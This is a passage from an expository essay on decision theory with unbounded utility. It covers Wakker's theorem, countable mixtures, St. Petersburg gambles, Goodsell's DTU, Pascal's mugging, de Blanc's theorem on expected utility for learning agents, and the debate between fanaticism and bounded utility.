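The same is true of another act g. If every term for f is at least as large as the corresponding term for g, then E(f) is at least as large as E(g). If one term is also strictly larger, then E(f) is strictly larger than E(g). This requires finite sums, because adding 1 to an infinite sum does not make it larger. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) agrees that no very significant problems can arise if every gamble has a well-defined expected utility.

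If probability is only finitely additive, the principle can fail even for step acts. Suppose you toss a fair coin and then pick a positive integer. After tails, each integer n has probability 1/2ⁿ. After heads, each n has half that probability, 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The probabilities after heads add up to only 1/2, and the other 1/2 belongs to no particular integer, which finite additivity allows. Given any n, tails is twice as probable as heads, so heads has probability 1/3. A bet that pays utility 1 on heads and 0 on tails is therefore worse than a sure 0.4 given each n. But overall the bet is better than a sure 0.4, because heads has probability 1/2.

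This failure does not depend on unbounded utility. The probability in Savage's model is never countably additive, and we can build an example of this kind from any probability that is not countably additive. So anyone who defends bounded utility by appeal to the Countable Sure-Thing Principle has to give up Savage's model as well. Wakker's theorem does allow countably additive probabilities.

### Mixing infinitely many acts

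Keeping all expected utilities finite means that the domain cannot be closed under countable mixtures. A mixture of acts is a lottery that selects one of them. Constant acts worth 2, 4, 8 and so on all belong to the domain, but the lottery that selects the act worth 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ is the St. Petersburg gamble, which does not. Finite mixtures don't cause this problem, because a weighted average of finitely many finite numbers is finite.

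Russell and Isaacs also defend Countable Independence, the principle that replacing the parts of any countable mixture with better ones improves the mixture. We can regard the St. Petersburg gamble as a mixture of its prizes, or as a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. If the gamble is better than each prize, then replacing each prize with a copy of the gamble must improve the mixture. The gamble would then be better than itself, which is impossible, so Countable Independence rules out unbounded utility.

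Countable Independence also rules out the preferences of an imaginary Methuselah. However small the probability, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would prefer that chance of getting them to a sure dollar. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences reasonable but also find the case for Countable Independence strong, and they say they are "not sure what to think".

In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano derived a similar contradiction without assuming that preferences are complete or transitive, or that there is a utility function. He made three assumptions about preferences among lotteries:

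- Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is a baseline outcome x₀ and an endless sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that a fair coin toss between x₀ and xₙ₊₁ is better than xₙ for sure.
- Replacing every part of a countable mixture with something better makes the mixture better.

Now consider the lottery

L = ½x₀ + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + 1/16 x₃ + …

Suppose we replace each xₙ in L with a coin toss between x₀ and xₙ₊₁. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery must be better than L. But it yields x₁ with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, x₂ with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on, which leaves a probability of ½ for x₀. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L would have to be better than itself.

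Christiano's second result uses both gains and losses. Suppose a lottery yields utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …. If we group the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every group has a negative expected utility, starting with ½ − ¾ = −¼. If we leave the first outcome on its own and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group has a positive expected utility. A person who thinks that a mixture of bad lotteries is bad and a mixture of good lotteries is good must therefore judge this lottery both worse and better than 0.

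Both results assume that preferences cover every probability distribution over outcomes, whereas Wakker's domain leaves some out. It can contain all the outcomes, but it can't contain either lottery, because the expected utility of L is infinite and that of the second lottery is undefined.

Readers gave Christiano much the same reply. They pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory needs only finite mixtures. A set of gambles with finite expected utilities can be closed under finite mixtures, and it can also remain closed when a person learns that some event of positive probability has happened. Christiano agreed that it is plausible to reject his starting point, but he had doubts about a stricter proposal, on which each decision has only finitely many possible outcomes. If a child may grow up to face any of infinitely many decisions, her parents face an infinite mixture when they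 decide how to raise her. This is also a worry for Wakker's domain. If the values of the child's possible decisions had no upper limit, and their probabilities fell too slowly to compensate, her parents' choices would lie outside the domain even if all of hers lay inside it. Closure under finite mixtures is enough to avoid the contradictions, but it does not guarantee that every choice a person faces is in the domain.

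### Gambles valued above their expected utility

Even gambles with a finite expected utility can cause problems in a theory without truncation-continuity. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show this for de Finetti's theory in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. In de Finetti's theory, a person names a price at which she would either buy or sell a gamble. Her prices are coherent if no finite set of trades at those prices would make her lose for sure.

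Let X pay the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. Its expected value is 2, but a price of 3 is also coherent. If an agent buys X for 3, she makes a large profit when the coin takes long enough, and no finite set of bounded bets can cancel that profit in every state. If she sells X for 3, she makes an average profit of 1, and bounded bets at fair prices cannot turn this into a sure loss. Seidenfeld and colleagues call the extra 1 in the price a boost.

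A boost forces her to distinguish between gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Suppose Y pays X + 1 if a second coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and Y′ does the reverse. Like X, both pay 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Together they always pay X + 2. If her price for X is 3, her prices for Y and Y′ must therefore add up to 5, so they cannot both be 3. All three prices can be equal only if they are 2.

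Truncation-continuity rules out the boost. Someone who values X at 3 prefers it to a sure 2.5, but every capped version of X is bounded and worth less than 2.

Cassese finds the same kind of extra value in a setting close to Savage's, where the domain need not contain all step acts. There the value of an act is its expected utility plus a second term, which Cassese calls a bubble by analogy with finance. The bubble is 0 for every bounded act. To measure it, we keep only the consequences beyond some level and see what value remains as that level rises. If X has a value of 3, the remaining value approaches 1, even though the probability of the remaining prizes approaches 0. Cassese removes the bubble with an axiom under which changing an act on a sufficiently improbable event makes little difference to its value.

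Seidenfeld and colleagues considered another continuity principle that would remove the boost. It requires that if a series of acts approaches an act from below in every state, the values of the acts in the series approach the value of that act. They were unwilling to require this, because it rules out probabilities that are only finitely additive. Truncation-continuity does not rule them out, since people who rank bounded acts by expected utility satisfy it for those acts whether their probabilities are countably additive or only finitely additive. Seidenfeld and colleagues hoped for a theory between Savage's, in which utility is bounded, and de Finetti's, which allows boosts, and Wakker's is such a theory.

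### Ranking the excluded gambles

Goodsell instead adds axioms to rank the gambles Wakker leaves out. His theory, DTU, keeps the sure-thing principle and Savage's requirement that the person can compare all acts, and it assumes that utility is unbounded. It also has stochastic dominance, the principle that shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones always improves a gamble. So a St. Petersburg gamble with one extra unit of utility in every state is better than the ordinary one, although both have infinite expected utility.

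To prove most of the axioms consistent, Goodsell truncates each gamble by replacing utilities above some level t with t and those below −t with −t. He then counts one gamble as at least as good as another if its truncated expected utility is at least as high for every sufficiently large t. This leaves some pairs unranked, because the gamble with the higher truncated expected utility can keep switching however large t gets. He ranks those pairs using a non-principal ultrafilter, which mathematicians can prove exists but cannot explicitly construct.

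DTU gives up the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. Let Z be a St. Petersburg gamble that pays 2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Let W pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ if a second coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. Given any n, W is worth 2ⁿ + 1, which is more than Z pays, so the principle implies that W is better. But W and Z offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good. Working in de Finetti's theory, Seidenfeld and colleagues use gambles like these to argue that a coherent person cannot always be indifferent between gambles with the same probabilities. Goodsell keeps the indifference and rejects the principle, so someone who follows DTU can end up in Lin's doorstep situation. DTU must also give up P7, because with unbounded utility it would lead to the same contradiction as in Savage's theory.

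DTU also does not imply that people should rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility, even when it is finite. With its payments as utilities, X has an expected utility of 2, but every truncated version of it is worth less than 2. Goodsell's truncation ranking therefore places X below a sure 2, yet above every step act worth less than 2, so X has no step equivalent. The axioms allow both this ranking and the usual one. Goodsell thinks we should not simply add the expected-utility rule for such gambles, because the most natural argument for it relies on the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. On Wakker's domain, X is exactly as good as a sure 2.

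Many other comparisons remain open in DTU. For instance, if one gamble is better than another, the axioms do not guarantee that it stays better when we add the same utility to every outcome of both gambles, or when we double all their utilities. Goodsell shows that we can require this in both cases without contradiction.

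## Does the theorem help with fanaticism and Pascal's mugging?

Wakker's theorem keeps St. Petersburg gambles out of the domain, but unbounded utility also causes trouble with much simpler bets. A person whose utility has no upper limit will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a great enough one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Wakker's paper does not discuss it. According to *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020), the word came into use in this sense about two decades later.

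### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence, because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs every finite loss. His argument depends on a consequence with infinite utility. In Wakker's theorem every utility is a real number, and the condition of fine events, like Savage's P6, rules out infinite utilities.

This does not refute the wager. Someone who values salvation as Pascal did violates the condition, so the theorem does not apply to her.

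In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published Pascal's mugging, a variant of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal is almost certain this is a lie. Yet if his utility is unbounded, the mugger can try to name a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it is worth more than the wallet.

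In the simplest version of Pascal's mugging, handing over the wallet leads to a huge but finite good if a very improbable event occurs, and to a small loss otherwise. Because this act has only two possible consequences, it is a step act, and Wakker's domain must contain every step act. The restriction that excludes the St. Petersburg gamble therefore does not exclude the mugging.

### From unbounded utility to fanaticism

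Let a sure good have utility v, let getting nothing have utility 0, and let p be any probability above 0.

- Since utility has no upper limit, some consequence has a utility greater than v/p.
- A step act that yields this consequence with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility greater than p × v/p = v.

So the person prefers the step act. A chance of 10⁻²⁰ at a utility above 10²⁰ beats a sure utility of 1. An event with the required probability always exists because events in this theory can be divided in any proportion.

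Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the same proof for what they call recklessness and note that the converse also holds. If no utility exceeds M, then a chance smaller than v/M of any prize is worth less than v. People who maximise expected utility are therefore fanatics if and only if their utility has no upper limit. If their utility has no lower limit either, they will also accept any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible one.

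Both options are step acts, so the first stage of Wakker's proof already determines how the person ranks them, without truncation-continuity. Savage's theory excluded fanatics only because it bounded utility. Wakker's theorem allows unbounded utility, so it does not exclude them. It does not require anyone to be a fanatic either, since a person with bounded utility can also satisfy all nine conditions.

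Not every fanatic has to pay the mugger. Fanaticism concerns prizes that grow while their probability stays fixed, but a mugger who promises more may become harder to believe. Suppose Pascal gives a promise of utility N a probability of 1/N². Its expected utility is then N × 1/N² = 1/N, so the mugger makes his offer less attractive by promising more. If the probability is instead 1/√N, the expected utility is √N, and some promise will be large enough to make paying worthwhile. Whether a fanatic should pay therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall as the stakes rise, and so does whether a person's real options belong to Wakker's domain at all.

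### Do real options have finite expected utility?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that nobody could face a St. Petersburg gamble. He wrote in 1965 that anyone who offers one is a liar "pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". He gave the same answer for prizes in years of happy life, which nobody can guarantee either. If he was right, the domain can leave out these gambles and still include every gamble that people could actually face.

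Goodsell replies that the bookmaker need not be reliable. It is enough that the probability of payment shrinks slowly as the debt grows. For instance, suppose the bookmaker honours a debt of 2ⁿ with probability 1/n. He then pays a prize of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, only one time in a hundred. The expected utility is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which is still infinite. If he pays with probability 1/n² instead, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, and the gamble can be in the domain. Jeffrey gave no reason to expect the faster decline. Goodsell compares the number of happy lives in the universe with the number of stars or the mass of gold, and he thinks it optimistic to draw conclusions about such quantities from decision theory.

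Martin Smith and Frank Hong have tried to exclude the gambles in another way. They hold that whatever a person knows has probability 1 for her, and that she always knows some limits on what her options could lead to. On this view, you know in advance that a fair coin will not land heads 100 times in a row, so the largest St. Petersburg prizes have probability 0. Goodsell objects that you would still become more certain that the coin will not land heads 100 times in a row if you saw the third toss land tails.

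He also asks us to imagine a dart thrown at a board. Either the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, which is hard to believe, or the board has infinitely many separate regions E₁, E₂, E₃, … that each have a positive probability of being hit. In the second case, a gamble that gives utility 1/P(Eₙ) if the dart lands in Eₙ has infinite expected utility, because each region adds 1 to the sum. Smith and Hong would have to show that nobody could be offered this gamble.

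### De Blanc's theorem

A theorem about agents that learn from experience makes the problem look much more widespread. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that chooses a number as its input to an unknown environment and receives another number as the result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs so far. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

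- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits the results so far. An environment is computable if some computer program can work out its result for every input.
- If we number all programs, these probabilities never fall below some positive function of the program's number that a computer can calculate. They may shrink extremely fast, but not faster than every computable rate.
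- The utility of results is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below some unbounded computable function.

He proves that the expected utility of an untried input never converges. Let k be such an input, and let B(j) be the largest result that any of the first j programs gives for k. No computable function F is greater than B everywhere, because for any F we can write a program that finds its own number p and outputs F(p), so B(p) is at least F(p).

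De Blanc turns the program that produces B(j) into an environment that fits all the data so far but gives, for any new input, a result whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. This environment may be very improbable, but 1 divided by its probability is at most some computable function of j, and B(j) exceeds that function for infinitely many j. For each such j, the environment's probability times its utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many terms of this size cannot converge.

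In Savage's terms, the environments are the states and the inputs are the acts. If we give the agent coins to toss, so that it can divide events as finely as it likes, it can satisfy all nine of Wakker's conditions. It will then rank every step act by expected utility. But every act in Wakker's domain has a finite expected utility, and no untried input does, so the theorem doesn't cover any untried input. It covers only simplified bets that the agent may never be offered.

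The result depends on the assumptions about probability. De Blanc notes that theoretical models of AI such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI use probability distributions over all computable functions. A person could reject such distributions and give some computable environments zero probability, or reduce each environment's probability in proportion to what is at stake in it. Either change could make her expected utilities finite, but she would need a reason, other than saving her decision theory, to think that high stakes make an environment less likely. She could instead bound her utility function. De Blanc shows that if a utility function is computable, expected utilities converge if and only if it is bounded.

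### What bounded utility costs

Bounded utility gets rid of St. Petersburg gambles and fanaticism together. The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that it has absurd consequences of its own. Goodsell's version of his argument uses a coin toss and two options:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One person exists, has a happy life and gets an extra chocolate bar | 100n people are born; n have happy lives and the rest die painlessly as babies |
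| No chocolate | One person exists and has the same happy life without the bar | 100n people are born and all have happy lives |

Suppose happy lives can add only a limited amount of utility, and n is so large that n happy lives come within a tiny amount ε of the limit. Let the chocolate bar be worth 1. If the coin lands heads, the first option is better by 1. If it lands tails, the second is better by at most ε, although it saves 99n lives. Each result has probability 1/2, so a person who maximises expected utility must choose the chocolate, which Goodsell finds ridiculous.

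How large n has to be depends on the limit. Suppose N happy lives have a utility of

N × 10¹² / (N + 10¹²),

so that the first life adds about 1 and the total never reaches 10¹². If a chocolate bar is worth a millionth of a life, it outweighs the other 99n lives once n is about 10³⁰. That is far beyond any population we have experience of, and a defender of bounded utility may distrust intuitions about such numbers. A higher limit moves the problem to still larger populations but does not remove it.

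Beckstead and Thomas show that the opposite view is just as hard to accept. In their example, you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. You make 50,000 trades and die that night, holding a ticket that had a probability of less than 10⁻²¹ of giving you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

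There are only three ways to respond to such a series of trades. You can accept them all, which is fanatical. You can refuse some trade no matter how high the devil raises the payoff, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive. Every ticket is a step act, so Wakker's first condition rules out denying transitivity. Someone whose utility for years of life has no limit will therefore be fanatical. If her utility has a limit, she will be timid, because once her ticket's payoff is worth more than 99.9% of the maximum, no number of extra years can make up for the next 0.1% fall in probability.

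Timidity also makes the value of helping people depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If the total utility of happy lives has a limit, how close we are to it depends on how many happy lives there are in remote galaxies. With enough such lives, greatly improving the lives of everyone in extreme poverty on Earth would be worth almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, but they do not conclude that fanaticism is right.

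### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing vast numbers of blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson grants that preferring the research seems absurd, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in 1,000,000.

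He thinks his strongest argument is about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so there is some risky option you do not consider better than a safe one. You are also very uncertain how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was, although neither option can change it. If this uncertainty has the right form, adding it to both options makes the risky one at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some. By stochastic dominance, the risky option is then better overall.

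Now suppose you could spend years finding out what life there was really like. Whatever you learned would hold whichever option you chose, so you would again judge the risky option to be no better. You know this before you start, yet for now you have to judge the risky option to be better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind such arguments contradict fanaticism. Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that if one option is not better than another given any answer to some question, it is not better overall. Lin's ticket swap showed that St. Petersburg gambles violate this principle, and a fanatic who ranks all acts has to rank them.

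The argument from remote galaxies relies on separability, the principle that a background shared by both options doesn't affect which is better. To refute separability, Russell uses a gamble W that creates 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ. Two other gambles, X and Y, depend on W's result and an extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W with one life taken away from every outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy, decided by the same coin tosses, must be better than X here and Y there. But in every state X and Y together create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, so the two combinations are equally good.

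Both refutations need gambles that Wakker leaves out. Suppose utility is the total number of happy lives and every act has a finite expected utility. A shared background then adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options, so separability holds. If probability is also countably additive, Wilkinson's principle holds for the same reason as the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, explained earlier. A fanatic can therefore keep both principles on Wakker's domain without contradiction.

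This helps the fanatic, but it may not persuade anyone else. Russell considers a version of separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and asks what could justify it without also justifying the unrestricted version. The idea that distant, unaffected lives are irrelevant does not seem to depend on whether expected utility is finite.

Russell also shows that fanaticism is hard to avoid altogether. Let the utility of n happy lives be −1/2ⁿ, which never rises above 0. Adding one happy life to every outcome halves all the utilities, so a fixed background never changes a ranking. But if we count each unhappy life as −1 happy lives, then m unhappy lives have a utility of −2ᵐ, which has no lower limit. Someone with these utilities avoids fanaticism about great goods but is fanatical about great harms. Russell proves more generally that the sure-thing principle, the irrelevance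 of fixed backgrounds and a few further assumptions imply at least one of the two kinds of fanaticism. He does not know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the alternatives.

The debate has continued since then, for example in Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney argues that even bounded utility gives less protection than it seems to. In real decisions we rarely choose between a sure thing and a long shot. For example, a voter's candidate already has some chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly.

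A limit on utility may not help here. Suppose that utility lies between 0 and 1, and that the future is equally likely to be superb or terrible. Suppose also that these outcomes are so close to the limits that a modest improvement to either would add less than 10⁻³⁰ to its utility. Moving a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from the terrible outcome to the superb one adds almost 10⁻²⁰ to expected utility, about ten billion times as much. So a person with bounded utility will give up the sure improvement for a tiny shift in probability.

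Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow a person to have no preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of a far greater one, without being indifferent between them, rather than require her to prefer the sure good. Wakker's theorem does not allow this, because both options are step acts and its first condition requires her to prefer one or be indifferent.
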